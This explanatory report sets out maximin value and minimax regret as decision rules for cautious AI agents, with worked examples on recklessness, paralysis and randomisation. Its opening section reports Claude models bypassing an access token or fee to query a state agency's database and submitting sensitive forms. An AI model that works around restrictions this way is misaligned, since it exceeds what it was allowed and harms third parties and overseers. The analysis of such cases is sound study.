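# Minimax regret and maximin value as decision rules for cautious AI agents

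## What do maximin value and minimax regret tell an agent to do?

Maximin value and minimax regret are two rules for choosing between options when the decision-maker does not know which of several situations it is in and has no probabilities for them that it trusts. Under maximin value, the decision-maker takes the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, it takes the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option available in the same situation is smallest. Both rules come from mid-twentieth-century statistics. They matter for AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions on their own, because these agents often face this kind of uncertainty. An agent may have a wrong picture of its surroundings or of what its designers want, and some mistakes do far more harm than a missed opportunity.

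Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things its Claude models did on real websites during testing and internal use, such as submitting sensitive forms and getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) mentions a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish its task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, stopping at the fee would only have left a task unfinished, whereas going around it could be harmless or a trespass, depending on what the agency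 wanted. A designer who wants the agent to stop in such places, but not everywhere, needs a rule for weighing an unfinished task against a possible trespass.

An agent can be wrong about the world because its developers don't know what it will encounter. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers may not know which arrangements of objects are typical, and listing every awkward one may be impossible. Errors about the goal are at least as easy to make. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) explains that a full specification needs an exact number for every situation and action, and that people find it very hard to express their preferences this way. They also easily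 confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else. The agent then optimises a proxy reward, a stated or learned objective that may differ from what its designers want.

### The rules in words and in symbols

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, possibly at random. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones.

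All of this presupposes one known world and one known reward function. A cautious agent has instead a hypothesis set Θ, the collection of possible worlds, environments or reward functions that it guards against. (Other names for it are uncertainty set and ambiguity set.) For Regan and Boutilier the set holds every reward function that fits what a user has said so far, whether by stating bounds, by answering questions or through observed behaviour. Write V(π, θ) for the value of policy π if hypothesis θ is true. Maximin value then says:

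choose the policy π for which the minimum of V(π, θ) over all θ in Θ is highest.

Within one hypothesis, V(π, θ) is an average over chance events, such as a slipping wheel or a lost message. Worst-case reasoning applies only to uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

Regret needs one more quantity. Let Best(θ) be the highest value that any available policy reaches under θ. The regret of π under θ is

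R(π, θ) = Best(θ) − V(π, θ),

which is zero if π is the best policy for that hypothesis and positive otherwise. Minimax regret says:

choose the policy π for which the maximum of R(π, θ) over all θ in Θ is lowest.

Regret here means how far a policy's value falls short of the best alternative's, not an emotion. Regan and Boutilier describe the calculation as a game in which an adversary sees the agent's policy and then picks the reward function that makes this shortfall largest. The agent's best move is the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that maximum is δ, no other policy could have beaten it by more than δ, whichever hypothesis is true.

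Strictly, that guarantee means that the agent performs nearly as well as any policy could have in the same conditions. If every policy would end in disaster, a policy with zero regret would too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts minimax regret with the pursuit of high average performance and concludes that the agent "performs reasonably well" even in the least favourable conditions, which is a stronger claim than the guarantee supports.

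Sometimes the comparison is not with the best policy but with a fixed one. Baseline regret is the shortfall from a reference policy π₀, such as inaction or past behaviour:

baseline regret of π under θ = V(π₀, θ) − V(π, θ).

Dennis and colleagues cite work by Ghavamzadeh and others that minimises regret against a safe baseline, so that a new policy improves on the old one. Unlike ordinary regret, baseline regret can be negative, since the chosen policy may beat the baseline. A common baseline is the null action, which means doing nothing or taking some default that the designers assume to be harmless. That assumption can be wrong. Stopping is usually harmless for a program that reads web pages, but it is dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

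### Two worlds and two actions

Suppose an agent can either act or take the null action, and its hypothesis set contains two worlds, G and B. Acting has a value of 10 in G and −100 in B, while the null action has a value of 0 in both. In the example of the fee-guarded database, G would be the world in which the agency does not mind the query, and B the world in which it minds very much. The numbers are only illustrative.

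| Value | World G | World B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Null action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin value compares the entries in the last column, and 0 is higher than −100, so the agent takes the null action.

An action's regret in a world is the best value in that world's column minus the action's own value there. The best value is 10 in G and 0 in B.

| Regret | World G | World B | Largest regret |
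|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Null action | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret also selects the null action, because its maximum regret is 10, the payoff forgone in G, while the maximum regret of acting is 100. Maximin selects the null action for a different reason. It ignores the payoff from acting in G, so its choice would be the same if that payoff were 10 million, whereas minimax regret would select acting if the forgone payoff exceeded 100. The two rules' agreement therefore depends on the sizes of the two stakes, and on the agent having to choose a single action rather than randomize.

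Baseline regret is a third way to compare the actions in the same table. With the null action as reference, acting has a baseline regret of −10 in G and 100 in B, and the null action has 0 in both, so minimising the largest baseline regret again means not acting. The rule is equivalent to maximin value here because the reference has the same value in every world. When each value is subtracted from a constant, ranking actions by largest baseline regret gives the same order as ranking them by lowest value. A method described in terms of regret may therefore be a maximin method, depending on what it subtracts values from.

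The standard rule in economics and much of AI is to maximise expected value. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability, averages each policy's value across the hypotheses, and picks the policy with the highest average. If the agent gives world B probability q, the expected value of acting is 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, which is above zero when q is less than 1/11. An expected-value maximiser will therefore act if it thinks B has a 5% chance of being true, but not if it thinks B has a 20% chance. Maximin value and minimax regret don't use q, so both recommend the null action however likely or unlikely B is, as long as B stays in the hypothesis set.

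### Where the rules come from

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case approach in 1939. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces how Wald came to treat statistics as a branch of decision-making, in which a statistician chooses an action and suffers a loss that depends on an unknown state of the world. An expected-value calculation would need a prior probability for each state, and Wald held that such a prior may be unknown or may not exist. In that case, it seemed reasonable to choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. After von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of games in 1944, Wald recast the problem as a game against Nature. He thought a statistician who cannot know Nature's choice might sensibly act as if Nature were hostile, though he did not believe that it is. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved under rather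 weak conditions that such minimax solutions exist.

In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Leonard Savage noted that "loss" could mean two things. It could mean either negative income, which is the value V with its sign reversed, or regret, which is the gap between the most one could have earned in a given state and what one did earn. Savage thought the negative-income reading was "ultra-pessimistic" and without serious justification, and he interpreted Wald's principle in terms of regret. The two readings coincide when the best available income is zero in every state. In the example, this is true in world B but not in world G, so the two tables differ only in the G column.

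Textbooks and AI papers now credit maximin value to Wald and minimax regret to Savage. This convention is harmless, but it simplifies the history. Wald's 1949 paper discusses a simplified scoring in which a correct decision has loss 0 and a wrong one has loss 1. On this scale the best possible loss is always zero, so minimising the largest loss is the same as minimising the largest regret (leaving aside the cost of gathering data), and we cannot tell which one Wald was recommending.

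Regan and Boutilier remark that Savage suggested minimax regret, the rule that now bears his name, without endorsing it. In Giocoli's account, Savage thought an individual did not need the rule, because an individual always has some beliefs to average over. He defended it for groups whose members disagree, as a compromise that goes against no member's opinion more than necessary. His 1954 book became the classic case for maximising expected value, and by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure. That verdict concerned a programme to rebuild statistics, and it does not settle whether a designer should build either rule into a machine whose probabilities nobody trusts.

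### Two traps in the vocabulary

Wald wrote in losses, and minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the lowest value, so machine-learning papers often use "minimax" alone for what this report calls maximin value. Dennis and colleagues describe training methods in which an adversary builds environments for an agent to practise in. An adversary that tries to make the agent's reward as low as possible is known in the field as a "minimax adversary", and their table matches it to the maximin rule. Minimax regret corresponds to a different adversary, which looks for environments where the agent does much worse than it could have. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of agents that learn the wrong goal in training, avoids the confusion by calling the maximin objective "maximin expected value". Because the labels vary, it is safer to check whether a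 formula takes the difference between the agent's value and the best achievable value, as minimax regret does.

"Regret" has a second meaning. In online learning, where an agent chooses repeatedly and sees the results as it goes, regret usually means the total shortfall over all rounds, whereas Savage's regret applies to a single choice of policy. Dennis and colleagues say that one developed from the other, but a small total is a guarantee about long-run learning, which can be the wrong guarantee when a single early mistake is irreversible.

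### Paralysis, recklessness and sensible caution

To say whether a rule makes an agent suitably careful, one needs names for the ways of getting it wrong.

An agent is reckless if it has a non-negligible probability of taking an action that is catastrophic under some hypothesis when a harmless alternative exists. In the example, an agent that acts and one that acts only if a coin lands heads are both reckless, even though G may be the true world and the action may turn out well.

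Paralysis is the opposite failure. An agent is paralysed if it chooses the null action, or cannot rank its policies at all, although an almost harmless and much better policy exists. The null action in the basic example is not paralysis, because the only alternative there risks a loss of 100. But suppose the agent can first ask a question that reveals which world it is in and lowers its payoff by 1. Asking, and then acting only in G, yields 9 in G and −1 in B. Doing nothing would now be paralysis, yet an agent using maximin value would still do nothing, because 0 is higher than −1. An agent using minimax regret would ask, because the largest regret from asking is 1, compared with 10 for the null action. Maximin value can also leave an agent unable to rank its policies. If the hypothesis set also contains a world in which every policy loses 200, then every policy has the same lowest value,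 and maximin value gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Sensible caution means avoiding the catastrophes with a bounded loss of value, and gathering information when doing so sacrifices little. In the basic example, the null action meets this standard because it gives up at most 10. Once the agent can ask the question, asking it meets the standard instead. Wald's theory already accounted for gathering information. It counted the cost of experiments as part of the risk, and in the sequential tests he devised in 1943, the statistician decides at each stage whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or make one more observation.

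"Catastrophic", "much better" and "cheap" are matters of degree, so the designers have to set thresholds for them in each application. They also have to choose the hypothesis set carefully. If they leave out world B, acting has a lowest value of 10 and a largest regret of 0, and both rules lead the agent to act right away.

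## When do the two rules choose differently?

In the fee-guarded database example, maximin value and minimax regret both led the agent to the null action. Whether they agree elsewhere depends on Best(θ), which many papers write as V*(θ). Regret is Best(θ) minus the policy's own value.

The two rules choose alike when Best(θ) is the same number k under every hypothesis. A policy's largest regret is then k minus its lowest value, so the policy that maximizes the lowest value also minimizes the largest regret. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, sets the case k = 0 as an exercise. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) gives the general condition and adds that the rules differ outside such special cases.

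If Best(θ) is only roughly equal across the hypothesis set, varying by at most s, then switching from maximin to minimax regret lowers the agent's worst-case value by at most s. To see why, let k be the smallest Best(θ). If a policy's lowest value is L, its maximum regret is between k − L and k + s − L. So a policy whose lowest value is more than s below the maximin policy's has a larger maximum regret than the maximin policy does, and minimax regret will not select it. In the example, Best is 10 in world G and 0 in world B, so s is 10. Minimax regret can give a much lower worst-case value than maximin only if the agent could achieve far more in one world than in another.

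### Shifts and scales

Suppose that every outcome in world B is worth 200 more than before, whatever the agent does.

| Value, with 200 added in B | World G | World B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Null action | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Maximin now selects acting, as it would for any addition above 100. The regrets don't change, because the 200 raises Best(B) and the value of each action in B equally. Acting still falls short by 100 in B and the null action by 10 in G, so minimax regret still selects the null action.

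*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a British planner deciding how much electricity generating capacity to build. In some scenarios homes switch to hydrogen heating, so the total cost includes hydrogen infrastructure, which is hard to estimate and unrelated to generating capacity. That cost would determine the decision under a worst-case cost rule, but it cancels out under minimax regret, which compares options within each scenario.

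The level of value in a world sometimes matters, however. If the 200 is a real benefit to the same people, a designer might accept a loss of 100 where they are well off to gain 10 where they have nothing. Maximin, unlike minimax regret, can give this priority to the world where people are worse off. The priority makes less sense when the hypotheses are rival reward functions, because the zero point of a reward function is often a convention.

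The effect of levels can be odd. Suppose that a supervisor overrides the agent with probability one half, and that an override yields 0 in G and 200 in B whatever the agent chose. The expected value of acting is then 5 in G and 50 in B, and that of the null action is 0 in G and 100 in B. An agent using maximin now acts, even though its choice matters only when there is no override, and in that case acting is as dangerous as before. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) discusses a principle called Independence, which forbids this kind of reversal. Minimax regret satisfies Independence, while maximin satisfies only a weaker version that covers overrides yielding the same value in every world. However, minimax regret has the drawback of menu dependence, which maximin avoids.

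Their proof uses a device from Chernoff that shows how the two rules are related. If we add a constant to each world's column to make the columns' best entries equal, applying maximin to the new table gives the same result as applying minimax regret to the original. The rules therefore differ only in whether the best entries are made equal first.

Rescaling the values in one world can change the choice under either rule. Suppose an agent must pick one of two safeguards, the first with value −3 in G and 0 in B, the second with value 0 in G and −5 in B. The best value is 0 in both worlds, so the rules coincide, and both select the first safeguard. If all the values in G are doubled, the first safeguard's value there becomes −6 and both rules switch to the second. In the original example, multiplying G's values by 20 raises the regret of the null action from 10 to 200, so minimax regret switches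 to acting, while maximin's choice stays the same. An agent using minimax regret needs a common unit across its hypotheses, and an agent using maximin needs a common zero as well. Neither is given when the hypotheses are reward functions that nobody has put on one scale.

### Letting the agent toss a coin

If the agent doesn't have to commit to one action, it can act with probability p and take the null action otherwise. Its average regret is then 10(1 − p) in G and 100p in B. A higher p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 10/110, or about 9%. Minimax regret chooses this p, which gives a largest regret of about 9.1, compared with 10 for never acting. Maximin chooses never to act, because the average value in B is −100p, which falls as p rises.

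The same arithmetic appears in economics. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can split a population between two treatments. If the second treatment could beat the first by at most a, and the first could beat the second by at most b, minimax regret assigns the second treatment to a share a/(a + b) of the population. Acting could beat the null action by at most 10 and lose to it by at most 100, so its share is 10/110. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), minimax regret always randomises between two actions when the decision-maker does not know which is better. The largest regret is then ab/(a + b), compared with the smaller of a and b without randomising.

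Maximin puts everyone on one treatment in Manski's problem, but it can choose a mixture in other problems. With the original pair of safeguards, for example, both rules would have the agent use the first safeguard with probability 5/8. Maximin does not mix in the G and B example because B is the worst world for every value of p.

Manski argues for splitting because diversification limits the size of either possible mistake. That works when the harm is proportional to the share of people treated, but an agent that faces one irreversible decision gets no such benefit. If B is the true world, the agent has a one in eleven (9%) chance of causing the full loss of 100, which is reckless unless its designers regard that chance as negligible. Running many copies can make matters worse. If fifty copies randomise independently and a single trespass does all the damage, the chance of that damage in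 B is above 99%. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) states that when randomising means treating a fraction of a population, there must be no spillovers between the people treated and the rest, an assumption that this case breaks.

Evidence can reduce the need to randomise under minimax regret. In one example, a policy-maker has noisy estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. The effect at home may differ from the effect in the nearest comparison country by up to some bound, and no amount of data from abroad can reveal the actual difference. If the bound is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of the nearest country's estimate, the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive, which involves no randomising.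 Above that threshold there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and none is a simple cut-off on a weighted sum. One randomises whatever the estimate is, while another randomises only when the nearest country's estimate falls in a band around zero. Both have the same maximum regret, so a designer who wants less randomising can choose the second. This choice could matter a good deal for an AI agent, since telling it to use minimax regret may not fully determine what it does.

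### A jackpot in world G

If the payoff in G is a million instead of 10, acting can gain a million or lose 100, so minimax regret puts the probability of acting at 1,000,000/1,000,100, which is 99.99%. An agent using maximin still never acts. B hasn't changed, and an agent using minimax regret needs no evidence that G is likely, since G only has to be in the hypothesis set.

If acting could gain g or lose l, an agent using minimax regret acts with probability g/(g + l). This probability is below 1% only if the loss is more than 99 times the gain. Designers who rely on minimax regret for safety therefore have to limit the gains their hypotheses allow as well as include the catastrophes, since an over-optimistic hypothesis can do as much damage as a missing pessimistic one.

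### Paying for an answer

Suppose the payoff is again 10, but the question that reveals which world the agent is in lowers the agent's total payoff by c instead of 1. Asking, and then acting only in G, has a regret of c in both worlds. The smallest maximum regret achievable without the question was about 9.1, so minimax regret selects asking whenever c is below that.

One has to check that no mixture of asking, acting and doing nothing does better. Give G a weight of 10/11 and B a weight of 1/11. Acting then has an average regret of 100/11, the null action has the same, and asking has c. A mixture's average regret cannot be lower than the lowest of these, and its largest regret cannot be lower than its average. When c is below 100/11, no policy can improve on c. (The weights are a device for the proof, and the agent need not believe them.)

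An agent using maximin never pays to ask, because the answer helps only in G, which is not the worst world. If asking is free, it ties with doing nothing. Savage thought this indifference to information absurd.

Being able to ask a question at little loss also keeps the agent from gambling on a very large gain. With a million at stake in G, the agent would give up nearly 100 for the answer. If asking lowers its payoff by 1, it asks instead of gambling and then leaves the database alone in B, which puts it in a much better position than an agent with no one to ask. Savage thought that any case for minimax regret depends on situations like this, in which the smallest achievable maximum regret is low compared with the stakes, usually because someone can make an observation at little loss.

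One of Savage's examples combines a shift in payoffs with a chance to buy information. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or a penny and two dimes. The player must guess the type of the odd coin and pays 8 if wrong. Before guessing, the player may inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Whatever the player does, they also pay a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny or receive a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

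The tax and the bonus do not affect regret. Guessing by a fair coin toss has a regret of 4. Inspecting a random coin and guessing that the odd one is of the opposite type has a regret of 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7, since the guess is wrong only when the inspected coin is the odd one. Minimax regret therefore selects the inspection.

Under maximin, the tax determines the player's choice. The lowest incomes occur when the odd coin is a penny, so the player guesses "penny" without looking, which guarantees an income of at least −10. Inspecting would lower that guaranteed minimum to about −13.7. Without the tax and the bonus, the best income would be 0 in every world. The two rules would then coincide, and a player using maximin would also pay to inspect a coin.

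### A world in which everything goes badly

Maximin has looked like the safer rule so far, though a wasteful one, but with a different hypothesis set it is the less safe rule. Suppose there is also a world D in which acting and the null action both yield −1000, and a drastic action that yields −999 in D and −500 in the other two worlds. The drastic action could be shutting down a hospital's network because an attack might already be under way.

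| Value | World G | World B | World D | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −100 | −1000 | −1000 | 100 |
| Null action | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | 10 |
| Drastic action | −500 | −500 | −999 | −999 | 510 |

Maximin's worst-case reasoning leads it to select the drastic action, which is reckless. To gain 1 in D, which is lost whatever the agent does, the agent gives up 500 in B, where doing nothing would have been harmless, and even more in G. If the agent must choose a single action, minimax regret still selects the null action, whose regret in D is only 1. If the agent can randomise, it acts with probability 1/11, as it did before D was added to the hypothesis set. Regan and Boutilier explain the difference for uncertain rewards by noting that, under regret, a reward function counts against a policy only if some other policy does better under that same reward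 function.

Anderson and Zachary describe the same failure in planning, where one disaster scenario with high costs for every option can determine the decision. To check whether the problem occurs outside hand-picked examples, they drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The worst-case cost rule had an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret had about 0.329. Always choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325, so minimax regret closes most of the gap. But the test scores both rules by average cost, which neither is designed to minimize, and random costs of similar size include few disasters like D.

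World D determines the maximin choice because even its best outcome, −999, is lower than every outcome in the other worlds. Puppe and Schlag study this situation using the example of a firm that faces either a recession or a boom. One plan earns 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another earns 1 and 10. Both boom results are higher than both recession results, so maximin compares the plans only by their recession results and selects the second. Minimax regret selects the first, because it falls short of the better plan by only 1 in the recession, while the second falls short by 10 in the boom. If the second plan earned 19.5 in the boom, it would fall short by only 0.5, and minimax regret would select it too.

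A common defence of maximin holds that a few reasonable axioms force the decision-maker to focus on the worst state. This defence is weaker when the outcomes in good and bad states don't overlap, because a rule that ignores the bad states whenever there are good ones then satisfies the same axioms. A designer who bases the agent's behaviour on the worst state therefore needs some further argument. Minimax regret has no better support in this case, because its own axioms no longer single it out either.

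### Conditions on the hypothesis set

Under maximin, an agent that defaults to the null action will stay with it if there is a world where no policy beats the null action, and the null action does at least as well in every other world as it does in that one. World B is such a world in the original example. The null action's lowest value is then the highest that any policy can guarantee, and adding worlds in which acting is wonderful doesn't change this. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a version for decisions based on data, in which keeping the status quo is a maximin choice whatever the data show. The result is paralysis when the agent could have asked a question with little effort or taken a nearly harmless alternative.

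Dennis and colleagues give a theorem on when minimax regret is sensibly cautious. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then minimax regret selects such a policy, because its regret is smaller than the gap in every world, while a policy that fails where success was possible has a regret at least as large as the gap in that world.

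In the original example, 0 and 10 count as successes and −100 as a failure. The gap between the failure and the worst success is 100, which is larger than the difference of 10 between the successes, so the theorem applies and the agent does not act. With the jackpot, the successes range from 0 to a million, so the condition fails and the agent is no longer cautious. The theorem does not cover the coin-tossing agent either, because its average value in B, about −9, is neither a success nor a failure. A designer who wants the guarantee has to make the loss from a catastrophe larger than the loss from forgoing any success, and restrict the agent to policies that do not gamble between success and catastrophe.

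Adding hypotheses does not necessarily make either rule more balanced. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax solution. An agent that chooses only a probability of acting has n = 1, so at most two hypotheses determine its choice. A designer could add a hundred moderate worlds to G and B without changing the 9%, but adding one extreme world could change it greatly.

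Maximin's choice of the drastic action also depends on a one-point difference in world D. If the drastic action yielded −1000 there instead of −999, maximin could no longer rank the policies. Every policy would have zero regret in D, so minimax regret would choose as if D were absent. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that such ties under maximin are typical when both the new policy and the status quo can turn out arbitrarily badly, and Dennis and colleagues met a similar problem in training, with mazes that no agent could solve. A designer could try to break the tie by discarding any option if another does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This would remove the drastic action, because the null action now matches it in D and beats it in G and B. But acting and the null action would both remain, since acting is better in G and worse in B, and a maximin agent would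 still have no reason to prefer the harmless null action.

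## What are the objections to judging policies by worst-case value?

Savage called maximin value "ultrapessimistic" and illustrated its insensitivity to evidence with an example. A person about to use their ladder realizes it might be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one has a value of −1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using it has a value of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The lowest value is −1 for replacing the ladder and −10 for using it, so an owner who follows maximin replaces it.

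Now suppose that a free test gives the right answer 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, the plan of using it only if it passes has an expected value of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09, slightly worse than the −1 from throwing it away untested. The owner therefore discards even a ladder that has passed. A better test makes no difference as long as it can err. Savage wrote that the owner would throw the ladder away whatever the tests suggested, which is a little too strong, because a free, infallible test ties with throwing the ladder away untested. But even the smallest fee breaks the tie, so the owner refuses to pay for certainty, like the maximin agent that would not ask about the database.

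The same owner would pay for the test under minimax regret. Without the test, the smallest achievable maximum regret is 18/11, or about 1.6, which the owner gets by using the ladder with probability 2/11. Acting on the test result reduces the maximum regret to 0.09, so the test is worth about 1.5.

As in the three-coin example, the argument depends on the best achievable value differing between the worlds. Here that value is −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound.

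Savage's other case, from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, involves no disaster at all. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose chance p of landing heads is unknown, and then names a number x between 0 and 1 as a forecast of the next toss. The fine is (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and x² if it lands tails, so the expected fine is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the coin's randomness, which no forecast can reduce and which is largest when the coin is fair. A forecast of 1/2 has an expected fine of exactly 1/4 whatever p is, and any other forecast has a higher expected fine if the coin is fair. Maximin therefore selects 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret leaves out the second term because even the best forecast incurs it. The minimax-regret forecast uses the tosses, and its largest expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²). For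 a hundred tosses that is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 1/2.

A similar objection applies to minimax regret. In 1992, Parmigiani found relevant experiments that an agent using minimax regret would never pay for. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that one can always devise some experiment that such an agent would pay for, whereas in some problems no experiment has any value to an agent using maximin. An expected-value maximiser will also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments, so a single refusal doesn't discredit a rule.

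### The job in Chicago

A different objection comes from political philosophy. In 1971 John Rawls argued that people would reason by maximin if they had to choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that nobody could live by this rule. In his example, someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore selects the New York job, however unlikely the crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

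If the poor job is worth 0, the good one 10 and death −1,000,000, and one flight in ten million crashes, the expected value of flying is about 9.9. An expected-value maximiser would stay in New York only if the chance of a crash were above about one in 100,000.

Harsanyi's argument depends on a premise he calls continuity. He thinks it is irrational to let an unlikely event decide what you do no matter how small its probability is. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, the maximin choice stays the same, and it changes only when the crash becomes impossible and is removed from the decision table.

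Minimax regret also violates this premise. The largest regret is 10 for staying and 1,000,000 for going, so an agent that must pick one job stays in New York. Savage's objection favours minimax regret over maximin, but Harsanyi's counts against both, and he says the same problem affects all decision rules related to maximin.

Rawls had warned that counterexamples prove little, since every theory is wrong in some cases. Harsanyi answered that we can compare two rules only where they give different advice, and that in those cases expected utility always gives the reasonable advice. ("Utility" here means value on a scale that already reflects the person's attitude to risk.) His claim is plausible for flights, because airlines have long accident records, but less plausible when nobody has a reliable probability.

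The example also depends on treating the crash as a hypothesis. If V(π, θ) averages over chance events, and the hypotheses are crash rates between one in ten million and one in a million, the lowest expected value of going is about 9, so maximin selects the Chicago job.

### Worst cases over probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989) turned this idea into a general rule. The decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in C, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

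One motivation for judging policies by worst-case value is an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, all black or red, in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but to prefer betting on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because if black in urn B had a chance below one half, red would have a chance above one half, and a bet on red would be better than either bet on urn A. The pattern makes sense for someone who thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each bet by its worst-case expected prize, which is $40 for either bet on urn B and $50 for either bet on urn A.

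The rule follows from a set of axioms, two of which distinguish it from other rules. "Certainty independence" requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure result does not change which is preferred. "Uncertainty aversion" requires that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. In urn B, choosing a colour by tossing a fair coin wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 and each pure bet only $40. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if by worst-case expected utility over some closed and convex set of probabilities, which is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

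The size of the set determines how pessimistic the rule is. In the fee-guarded database example, acting has an expected value of 10 − 110q, where q is the probability of the bad world B. If C contains every q from 1% to 5%, the lowest expected value of acting is 4.5 and the agent acts. If C extends to 20%, the lowest is −12 and the agent takes the null action. A set with one distribution gives ordinary expected value, and a set with every distribution gives the original maximin rule.

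Restricting the set also answers Savage's objection. Suppose the ladder's owner puts the chance of a defect between 5% and 50%. Using the ladder untested could have an expected value as low as −4.5, so without a test the owner throws it away. Following the 99% test has an expected value of at least about −0.06, so the owner would pay up to about 0.94 for it. The owner would again refuse the test only if C contained distributions that make the defect practically certain. But the theorem does not determine which set a designer should choose, because it derives the set from preferences the person already has, and a new AI agent has none until somebody supplies them.

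### Is the caution in the right place?

Maxmin expected utility protects against having the wrong distribution, but not against bad luck within a distribution. Suppose a safe action gains 2 under one hypothesis and 10 under another. Under both hypotheses, a gamble has a 99% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of gaining 1,200. The gamble's expected value is 2.1, which is higher than the safe action's minimum of 2. An agent that uses this rule to be cautious will therefore take the gamble, despite the 99% chance of a loss.

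One response is to abandon the rule and build caution into the values assigned to outcomes. If losing 10 would be ruinous, its value should be far lower than −10, and an expected-value maximiser using the corrected value would decline the gamble. On this view, uncertainty is always a fact about what the agent knows, and there is no good reason to average over some of it while assuming the worst about the rest. If the environment is hostile, the agent can learn this and assign probabilities accordingly.

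The rule looks worse in a second example. Suppose a tennis match is over, and you know only that the probability that Anabel won should be 0 or 1. If C contains both distributions, you will refuse to stake 1 on either player, even for a prize of a billion, because you would lose the stake under one of the distributions.

Neither example seems decisive to a defender of the rule. Correcting the values also stops a maxmin agent from taking the gamble, so that case shows only that the rule can't replace getting the values right. The tennis example depends on the set of probabilities the agent considers. If the probability that Anabel won ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent accepts any bet that pays better than 9 to 1. Still, a designer could naturally write down "it must be one or the other", which would paralyze the agent.

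It is harder to say whether the agent can do without a set of probabilities. Savage believed in personal probabilities, but he granted that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many of them, and that a person may not know their own mind well enough to act on the number. In the database example, an expected-value maximiser acts if q is 8% and does not if q is 10%. Few designers could justify choosing one figure over the other. The economist Nehring agrees that aversion to ambiguity does not make Ellsberg's choices rational, but argues that someone without definite probabilities can rationally aim for a choice that is robust across a set of them.

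### Plans the agent later wants to break

Using a set of distributions creates a separate problem when the agent learns something partway through. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent will draw one ball and can bet either that it is red or yellow, or that it is black or yellow. Before the agent finalizes its bet, someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow.

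| Bet | Lowest chance of winning, before the draw | Lowest chance of winning, after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, the second bet is clearly better, since exactly 60 balls are black or yellow. If the ball turns out to be yellow, both bets win. If it does not, the agent updates every distribution in its set, and one of them now gives black zero probability, so the agent wants to switch to red. It could have predicted this from the start, because its choice of bet matters only if the ball is not yellow, and that is when it abandons its plan. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

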